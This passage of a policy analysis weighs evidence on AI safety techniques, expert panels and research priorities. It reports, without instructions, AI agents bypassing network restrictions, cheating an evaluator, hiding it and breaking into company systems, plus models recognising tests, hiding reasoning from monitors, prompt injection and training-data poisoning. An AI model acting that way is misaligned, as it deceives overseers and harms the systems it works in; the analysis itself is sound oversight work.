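Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams distinguish two ways for an independent team to check a finding. A result is replicable if the team gets it again by following the original set-up with its own materials. It is reproducible if the team reaches the same finding after changing the method or the data. Another team would replicate the Dosecheck result by getting 2% dangerous answers on the original 1,000 questions, and reproduce it by finding a similar drop on different questions. Researchers don't all use the two words this way, so officials should ask what a team did.

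Other fields show how much can go wrong. One project spent eight years trying to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer biology papers. It managed to repeat only 50, and the effects it found were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also describe a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Governments used it to support austerity, but other researchers later found missing data and calculation errors in the paper, and no consistent pattern across wealthy countries. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams repeat a suggestion that the paper helped justify the eurozone's debt limit of 60% of GDP, but the paper can't have inspired the limit, which dates from the 1992 Maastricht Treaty. The case is still a good warning against basing policy on one unchecked result.

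They propose three remedies for AI research: greater statistical power, preregistration and the publication of negative results.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose a technique truly cuts misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, as the simplest training did in Anthropic's experiment. With 100 test cases for each version of the model, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. With 500 cases each, they would find one about 80% of the time.

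A model can get a perfect test score and still fail in use. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. So 300 passes can't rule out a failure rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million medical questions a day could give nearly 10,000 bad answers a day.

Most AI experiments don't need human volunteers, so large tests are easier to run than in psychology or medicine. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want guidance on sample sizes and public computing power to support bigger experiments. This is probably their most practical proposal, since a funder can require applicants to justify the number of tests. But larger samples reduce only the errors due to chance, not those caused by a badly chosen benchmark.

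Publishing negative results also helps, because a useless technique can appear to work by chance. Suppose 20 teams independently test such a technique and each has a 5% chance of a false success. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will get a positive result. If the teams with negative results don't publish, officials will see only evidence in favour.

The history of sparse autoencoders supports this proposal. Smith and colleagues released their findings as informal notes because they didn't think the material suited a paper. Negative results can still be published, though, as Kantamneni and colleagues did at a leading conference. Officials can also consult Arb Research's annual review, which lists criticisms of many lines of safety research and tracks work that didn't succeed.

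Preregistration means publicly recording predictions and planned tests before running an experiment. It stops researchers from presenting a pattern they noticed afterwards as one they had predicted. Researchers in other fields generally recommend it, though they say it can add stress and lengthen projects.

Preregistration would be harder to apply throughout AI safety. Teams often find a useful method by trying many variations, as Kutasov and colleagues did, and can't say in advance which one will work. Many AI experiments are also quick enough that a team could run one privately and then register the result as a prediction. Preregistration makes most sense for the final test of a finished technique, especially if somebody else holds the test questions.

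It is unclear how much these reforms would improve safety research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue mainly from other fields and rough indicators, and don't measure how often AI findings fail when other teams check them. Their proposals for larger tests and more negative results are cheap enough to be worth adopting anyway, but requiring all studies to be preregistered would need better evidence.

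### What can government testers add?

Government bodies such as AISI can provide some of the independent evidence that papers lack. They don't sell the models they test, and they can run the same test on several companies' models. They can also keep their questions secret, which matters because a model's training data may include descriptions of a published test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training predated the report on blackmail.

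Testing a model does not by itself show whether a particular safety technique works. If a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, the reason could be a new safeguard, an older one or a lack of relevant knowledge. To find out what the new safeguard adds, testers need versions of the model with and without it, and only the developer can supply both.

Access to a model's internal activity is becoming more important too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Testers who can read only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more with each generation.

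Internal access can also help testers deal with models that recognise a test and behave differently. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's research on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where a simple way of altering the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Government testers could try something similar, but not through an ordinary chat window.

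Outside evaluators without access to a model's internals may detect bad behaviour but have to rely on the developer to explain it. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate an incident that arose during AISI's cybersecurity testing. Anthropic had the relevant expertise and access, but it also had an interest in the conclusion.

Time also limits what testers can learn. The 30 days of early access that the US government encourages may be enough to run existing tests, but probably not to develop new ones for an unfamiliar technique. Once a safeguard is in public use, testers also need the developer's records of how often it fails, how often it blocks legitimate requests, and what changed when the developer switched it on.

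## What do expert panels add, and how far can they be trusted?

Few officials have time to examine the evidence for every safety technique, so governments also ask panels of experts to review the research. Unlike a count of papers, a panel can compare studies that disagree, judge which results have held up, and tell officials what is still unknown. But its members bring their own opinions, so the choice of members can affect the conclusions.

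Governments can draw on at least four such panels. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027. AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford University, reports every five years, most recently in November 2026. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. (The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also draws on experts, but to set research priorities.)

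### How papers become an assessment

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | AI100 | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise evidence on emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Study AI's long-term effects on people and society | Help enforce EU rules on general-purpose models |
| Choice of experts | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads a separate writing team | The Secretary-General proposes names and the General Assembly appoints them | A standing committee appoints a study panel | The European Commission selects up to 60 |
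| Drafting | More than 30 writers | 40 members, with help from UN staff | The study panel, which had 17 members in 2021 | Members write advice and alerts |
| Outside review | Specialists, companies and civil society groups | Wider consultation after the preliminary report | The standing committee oversees the study | The Commission assesses each alert |
| Role of governments | They comment but have no veto | They appoint members but don't approve findings | None | The Commission decides whether to act |
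| Confidence and dissent | Contributors need not agree with everything | "Broad consensus", with the same caveat | A joint report with no formal confidence scale | Each alert must give reasons |

A panel's mandate determines which topics its reports cover. The UN panel is not allowed to assess military AI, so its reports leave out autonomous weapons. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered. They did this partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* had recommended a similar division, with a broad UN process and a separate annual report on advanced AI. The division is sensible, but an official who reads only the Safety Report will now miss much of what the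 EU and the OECD mean by trustworthy AI.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the Safety Report. A combined draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, the government nominees and a group of senior advisers. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. Governments can therefore point out mistakes but can't remove a finding they dislike.

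The UN panel worked much faster. It first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel was to consult outside experts more widely after publication, so readers should treat the report more like a draft than its status suggests. The disclaimer also seems to contain a mistake, since it describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

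The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that 195 governments approve its summaries line by line. This gives governments a stake in the result, but it slows the work and lets them soften the wording. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that IPCC assessments take six to seven years.

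Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says these countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the UN panel. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution governments adopted left the panel to write its own procedures, including those for reviewing drafts and handling conflicts of interest.

Members of the EU panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", with their reasons, if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its legal powers to investigate. The EU panel can therefore affect a company more directly than the other panels can, but it isn't meant to report regularly to the public on the whole field.

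### What have the panels found about safeguards?

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report published between editions, found clear progress in safeguards but no dependable solution. For example, developers' own figures show that prompt injection attacks, which use input designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeed less often than they used to, but a skilled attacker with ten tries still succeeds about half the time.

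A safeguard that seems good can still fail against repeated attempts. Suppose it stops 93% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. An official who hears that a model resists 93% of attacks should therefore ask how many times an attacker can try.

Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave when given certain prompts. Filtering harmful material out of training data seems to work better against complex dangers, such as help with building weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Watermarks can help people identify AI-generated content, but others can remove or forge them.

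Developers increasingly combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. The real figure is probably higher, because an attack that gets past one safeguard may well get past another. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence from actual use is still scarce, partly because the models, attacks and safeguards keep changing.

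The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI paid more attention to who can check safeguards. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English, so English benchmarks can miss safeguards that fail in those languages.

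The UN panel found more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but little evidence of how well they work. It also couldn't say whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will lead to gains across an economy, or how much AI increases the danger of a deliberately created pandemic. The account of these gaps is among the most useful parts of the report for a research funder, because few researchers writing an individual paper have a reason to list what their whole field doesn't know.

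The Safety Report and the UN panel agree on much, including that policymakers face an evidence dilemma and that reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, but their conclusions are not independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are UN panel members. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points. The panel's agreement shows that a broader group found the earlier assessment credible, which is useful, but less so than a fresh review of the same evidence would be.

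### How much changes between reports?

AI can change a lot before a panel's next report. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Researchers measure the length by how long the task would take a person. The growth between two reports is:

growth = 2^(months between reports ÷ months per doubling)

With annual reports and a seven-month doubling time, the growth between reports is a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 7), or about 3.3. With a four-month doubling time, it is 2³, or 8.

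| Time that passes | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if tasks double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the UN panel's drafting time) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months (an annual report) | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 5 years (AI100) | 380-fold | 33,000-fold |

The five-year figures illustrate why AI100 is better suited to questions whose answers shift slowly, such as how AI changes people's lives, than to helping a regulator judge which safeguards currently work. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

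Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That rise, at least threefold, fits the slower of the two rates. At those rates, half an hour would grow to between 1 hour 40 minutes and four hours after another year. By December 2026, the best agents were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The standard of reliability may differ, but an official relying on the February figure would badly underestimate current systems.

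A panel's findings about safeguards apply to the models that researchers tested. If new models work unsupervised for much longer, evidence from short tasks may be of little use in judging them. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean greater danger, though, and safeguards improve too.

### What do panels give up for speed?

The Safety Report addresses this by publishing shorter updates between editions. The first covered capabilities and risks, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. A six-month interval would reduce the growth between reports, but only to between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold.

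They also get less review. The full 2026 report thanks 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and 71 individual reviewers. The *Second Key Update* thanks three people for comments, although the panel of government nominees also gave feedback. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version of the first edition, thanked only five British organisations and three individuals. Acknowledgements are a rough guide to the quality of a review, but the difference is large.

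The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responds to events with thematic briefs. Its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published on 21 September 2026 and examined what AI agents did during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July. According to the brief, the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

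Less than three months after the incident, governments had an account that drew on disclosures by both companies and an outside investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. But this speed meant the account was an "advance unedited version". Oweke says that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available. This is a good way to publish quickly, provided officials notice the changes.

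The panel was less careful in its publicity than in its description of the evidence. The brief didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That conclusion is very broad for a brief built around one incident, even with wider research behind it. Officials can rely on the account of the incident much more than on this claim.

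A long review can miss mistakes too. In 2007, the IPCC wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim from a campaign group's report, not from peer-reviewed research. The error got through review, and the IPCC didn't acknowledge it until 2010. A quick brief will probably contain more errors, but a panel that can correct an error in a week may mislead fewer people than one that takes three years.

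### How good is expert judgement?

Climate research gives some reason to trust scientific assessments. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007, some of them from IPCC reports, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

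But climate modellers had well-understood physics and long temperature records. AI experts have neither, and their forecasting record is much worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and forecasters with excellent track records to predict future risks and AI progress. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the forecasters gave it 2.3%. Several AI systems reached that standard in 2025, which the UN panel notes was much earlier than many experts had expected.

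One surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the same exercise. Officials should therefore trust a panel's description of current evidence much more than its predictions of what AI will do in five years.

Panels can also avoid being wrong by saying very little. Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. That statement is almost impossible to disprove, so it hardly helps a policymaker choose between plans. But they also use work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe more specific scenarios, which later readers can check.

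The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries tended to read these phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They understood the phrases better when the numbers appeared beside them. AI panels could easily put numbers beside such phrases in their forecasts, though a precise percentage would be misleading where members have little evidence for it.

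### Does consensus hide disagreement?

The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to record disagreements as well as consensus, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the preliminary report obscures those disagreements. Readers learn that no member necessarily agrees with every point, but not which points members dispute or how many dispute them. A finding that 39 members strongly support could look the same as one that 21 reluctantly accept.

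More discussion won't necessarily settle these disputes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, participants exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes for persuading others. At the end, the typical specialist still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, compared with 0.38% for the typical skilled forecaster. A panel of both groups could agree that the risk "deserves attention", but that wording would hide an eightfold difference in their estimates.

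Consensus can also make findings too cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists have tended to underestimate some changes because they fear sounding alarmist. A cautious consensus is still useful as a minimum. If experts who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI all accept that attackers can get past current safeguards, an official can rely on that finding.

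The UN panel does report some conflicting evidence. It says that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes this contrast as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions, but the two studies may simply have measured different groups of workers. The panel is more careful later in the report, where it says that research doesn't yet support a clear conclusion about jobs.

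Tucker and colleagues suggest that the UN panel explain how it makes decisions when members disagree, set out competing views and publish its responses to outside experts. The IPCC already publishes review comments with the authors' replies, and its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. A panel with a few months and a small staff couldn't handle that many, but it could publish a short list of the main disagreements and say roughly how members divided.

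### Who gets chosen, and who pays?

Tucker and colleagues suspect that the panel's membership influenced its choice of topics. They say the preliminary report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members research, and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. But the report has substantial sections on jobs, health, human rights, culture and children, so the imbalance is easier to see in its headline warning than in its contents.

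The first thematic brief is a better example for the critics. In July, the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among its likely topics. It then began with loss of control, a subject Bengio has campaigned on for years. But the panel had also said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and a real break-in by AI agents was clearly one. It should still explain why it chose this topic over the others.

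The brief's framing was controversial too. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) say the brief treats a company's poor security and oversight as a mystery about the model. They would rather governments held the company liable than looked for a technical fix. They also object to describing AI agents as "willingly" taking risks for each other, because text a model produces isn't evidence of human-like intentions.

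They are right that such language can draw attention away from the people in charge. But the panel's press release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the brief discusses liability. A company can be careless and also train a model that looks for ways around its limits. Governments may need to fix both problems, because researchers won't learn how to train a safer model from a lawsuit alone.

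Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* about the panel's definition of AI, which doesn't mention the people who build it. The definition could matter if governments copy it into law. The panel's report as a whole doesn't leave developers out, though, because it states elsewhere that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

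Some members also have ties to industry. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Ties to a cause can matter too. Bengio, for instance, works at LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer forms of AI. Neither kind of tie proves bias, and excluding everyone who has one would remove many of the most knowledgeable people. A panel without industry experts might also miss errors that an insider would spot.

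The panels handle conflicts of interest differently. The AI Act requires members of the EU panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish their interests. Companies can review drafts of the Safety Report, but its independent writers control the text. AI100 began with money from Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Mary Horvitz. The UN panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel didn't publish the amounts, any conditions or its members' individual interests.

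They recommend full public declarations, and a committee that can require members to step aside from particular decisions. They set a good example by disclosing that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Declarations wouldn't show whether a member's job had influenced a finding, but readers would at least know which findings to check. This would take the UN panel very little effort, so the panel should do it before the 2027 report.

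### Can governments simply ignore a panel?

The US government has distanced itself from the two international panels. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and the UK, nominated experts for the 2026 Safety Report, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

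American experts and companies still took part. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are American, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the Safety Report. The lack of US government support therefore hurts the panels' political influence more than their expertise. This is still a serious problem, because most of the leading AI companies are American and Washington has more power over them than any other government.

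The other two panels depend less on international support. AI100 has no government backing and doesn't need any. The EU panel is based on a law that applies in all 27 member states, though the Commission can still decide not to act on an alert.

Advice without legal force can still influence policy. According to Velasco and colleagues, a UN committee has assessed the health effects of radiation since 1955 without any power to set standards, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings in their standards. IPCC assessments provided the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement, although governments have often done less than those assessments implied was necessary. Velasco and colleagues think keeping assessment separate from regulation helps a panel stay credible. Governments may also be more willing to accept unwelcome evidence if it doesn't automatically bind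 them.

AI panels are too new to have a comparable record. Australia provides an early example of uptake, though a much smaller step than changing a law or a research budget. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) summarises the Safety Report's findings on safeguards for Australian readers and names the country's representative on the advisory panel.

Panels probably matter most to governments that can't assess AI themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States and the UK can check a panel's findings against their own tests. A small country's only other source may be the companies that want to sell it AI, so it would gain the most from a panel that states clearly how sure it is and where its members disagree.

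## How do experts decide which safety problems deserve research first?

Expert panels tell officials what researchers don't yet know, but funders also have to decide which gaps to fill first. Experts have set priorities by negotiating a shared list at a conference, by scoring topics in a survey, and by writing agendas for their own institutions. Most of these lists prioritise testing and monitoring advanced AI. They differ much more on theory, fairness and work outside the model.

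### A list that rivals could sign

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a conference on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from China and the United States, and officials from several governments. A planning committee of eight academics prepared a draft from the first International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other frameworks. Participants commented in writing and in person. The writers revised the text over several rounds to keep the points of broad consensus, and published it 12 days after the conference.

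The list has three divisions:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how severe and how likely a harm is.
- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- **Control:** monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves.

Tegmark and colleagues focused on general-purpose AI and left out policy research. They also identified work that competitors could share without giving up much, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

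Negotiation shows what competing companies and countries can all accept. But the list doesn't rank its topics, so it is little help to a funder who can afford only three. Participants probably also find it easier to add a colleague's topic than to argue for removing it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the result of a second conference, involving 13 countries. Societal resilience, previously a small part of control, became a fourth division because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention wasn't enough. The new edition gives special attention to misuse, AI that undermines oversight, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

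It also groups research by policy area, which makes it easier for a ministry to use. On child safety, for example, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. They also say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. An urgent problem may therefore need enforcement more than research.

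### Scoring 105 topics

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, tried to rank research topics by surveying experts. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics. The team invited 515 researchers to score the topics they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described their background, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

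Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

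O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on each scale.

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
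| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large models can still generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training finds its way to a good model | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

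The exact order of the topics means very little. Only three people scored the top topic for importance, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third. The published list of the 15 most promising topics also contains a mistake. Topics were supposed to average at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two on the list fall short on tractability, and two that qualify are missing. One of the missing topics is how to build AI that respects different people's values.

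The broad pattern is more believable. Nine of the 15 listed topics involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while the theory of deep learning is near the bottom.

Respondents agreed much more about some topics than others. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with variance, which is higher when scores are further from their average. Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities had the most ratings (16) and the lowest variance, 0.29. Designing AI systems that people can prove safe had the highest variance, 2.80. That topic's importance scores averaged 3.92 and varied at least three-quarters as much as is possible with that average, so most respondents probably thought it very important and a few thought it hardly mattered, rather than most of them mildly approving.

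Experts were also divided on interpretability, the largest safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences. They ranked checking and applying its methods 13th, with little disagreement, but ranked analysing a model's individual features and circuits 60th, with the second-highest variance of all. This fits the doubts other researchers have raised about sparse autoencoders.

### Three rules, three winners

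The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the scores. Suppose five experts rate three topics:

| Hypothetical topic | Importance scores | Average importance | Average tractability | Importance × tractability | Share giving importance a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping thieves from copying a model | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | **4.4** | 3.0 | 13.2 | 40% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | **17.6** | 0% |
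| Proving mathematically that a system is safe | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 6.8 | **60%** |

Theft prevention ranks first on average importance, but testing ranks first once the experts consider what the money could achieve. Mathematical proof has the largest share of top scores, even though two of the five experts think it nearly worthless. A funder with a small budget and two years to show results should probably choose testing. One that can spend heavily for a decade has more reason to choose theft prevention, and one that wants a few high-risk, high-reward projects might fund mathematical proof.

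Multiplying the averages also treats the scores as more exact than they are. In the IAPS survey, controlling access to AI systems ranked 44th, two places above research on goals and lifelong learning in AI agents. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the two topics would have swapped order.

Access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other security topics had a similar gap, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund such topics through larger, longer programmes. The AI security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND handled this gap by publishing separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness, based on advice from more than 20 experts. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most cost-effective priorities were basics such as assessment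 protocols and incident response, while the most important tended to need government action or difficult technical research. A small charity and a finance ministry could therefore reasonably fund different priorities based on the same advice.

### Asking the experts twice

IAPS asked its experts once, whereas in a Delphi study, experts score on their own, see a summary of the group's answers, and then score again. MIT Sloan describes the aim as clarifying where experts agree and disagree. Organisers usually keep answers anonymous so that junior experts don't simply follow a famous one.

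Suppose four experts rate a topic's tractability at 4 and a fifth rates it at 1 because she knows of an unpublished experiment that failed. If the organisers circulate her reason, the others may lower their scores. If they circulate only the average, she may raise hers to fit in. The scores converge either way, but the group uses her knowledge only in the first case. Officials should therefore ask why experts changed their scores as well as how closely they agreed.

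In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method with 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks. According to MIT's website for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the five risks with the most severe expected harm are dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so these figures don't measure the chance of mass death alone.

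The study ranks risks rather than research. Competition between AI companies, for example, can be very dangerous even if no laboratory technique can stop it, and the researchers suggest that such problems may need competition policy or international agreements. The IAPS survey did include a topic on preventing concentrated power, but too few people rated it for it to be ranked.

The experts also estimated what the risks would be if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. These estimates are probably a better guide for funders than the first ranking, because they show where experts think such precautions will fall short.

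### What an institution chooses for itself

A single institution can set its own priorities without persuading others to share them. In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), UK AISI prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI makes worse. It also favours solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. AISI chose six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and AI's influence on people.

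These criteria make sense for a government body with security expertise. But AISI gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close other topics came to being chosen. It also keeps some of its methods and aims secret, including details of its work on dual-use science (scientific abilities that people could misuse). This secrecy is a reasonable precaution, but it means other funders can't be sure which gaps AISI is already filling.

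UK AISI's alignment team has a more systematic way to find research topics. It worries that researchers choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter more, so it starts with a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for missing evidence. For example, a developer might argue that an AI agent can't sabotage its code because a second model checks everything it writes. This argument holds only if the agent can't hide sabotage from the checker. If nobody can show that, finding a way to show it becomes a research topic, even if the work is dull or difficult.

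AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. The call for proposals from CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, lists 11 areas, including complexity theory, cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. This selection differs greatly from the top of the IAPS ranking.

### Where do the lists agree?

| Topic | Singapore Consensus | IAPS survey | AISI |
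|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A priority in both editions | Six of the top ten topics | Central to its own research |
| Monitoring AI systems | Part of the control division | Monitoring agents ranked fourth | One of the Alignment Project's 11 areas |
| Societal resilience | A separate division since 2026 | Outside the survey's scope | One of six risk areas |
| Learning theory | No separate division | Similar topics near the bottom | One of the Alignment Project's 11 areas |
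| Fairness | No separate division | Too few ratings to rank | Not one of the six risk areas |
| Child sexual abuse material | A priority in 2026 | No separate topic | An emerging interest in 2025 |

The two lists differ most sharply over theory. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for research on how the training process shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. A very similar topic came second to last in the IAPS survey. But the survey asked what $10 million could achieve in two years, which puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, and only three people rated that topic. AISI was also looking for neglected areas, so a low score from other experts wouldn't necessarily deter it. Because the two lists were made for different purposes, neither shows that the other is wrong.

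Some topics have their own entry on only one of these lists. Complexity theory, for example, is one of the Alignment Project's areas. Only the IAPS survey includes the safety of whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a human brain, but too few people rated that topic to rank it. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the survey.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, starts from what governments need and covers technical tools for making and enforcing rules, such as ways to verify a company's claims about its model. It doesn't rank these tools, but both the Singapore Consensus and the IAPS survey drew on it. Casper and Mindermann now say that hardware that lets companies prove they are keeping their promises is useful in every policy area, but a similar topic ranked 49th in the IAPS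 survey and divided respondents. It might have scored higher if more of the respondents had been officials, since they would be the ones using it.

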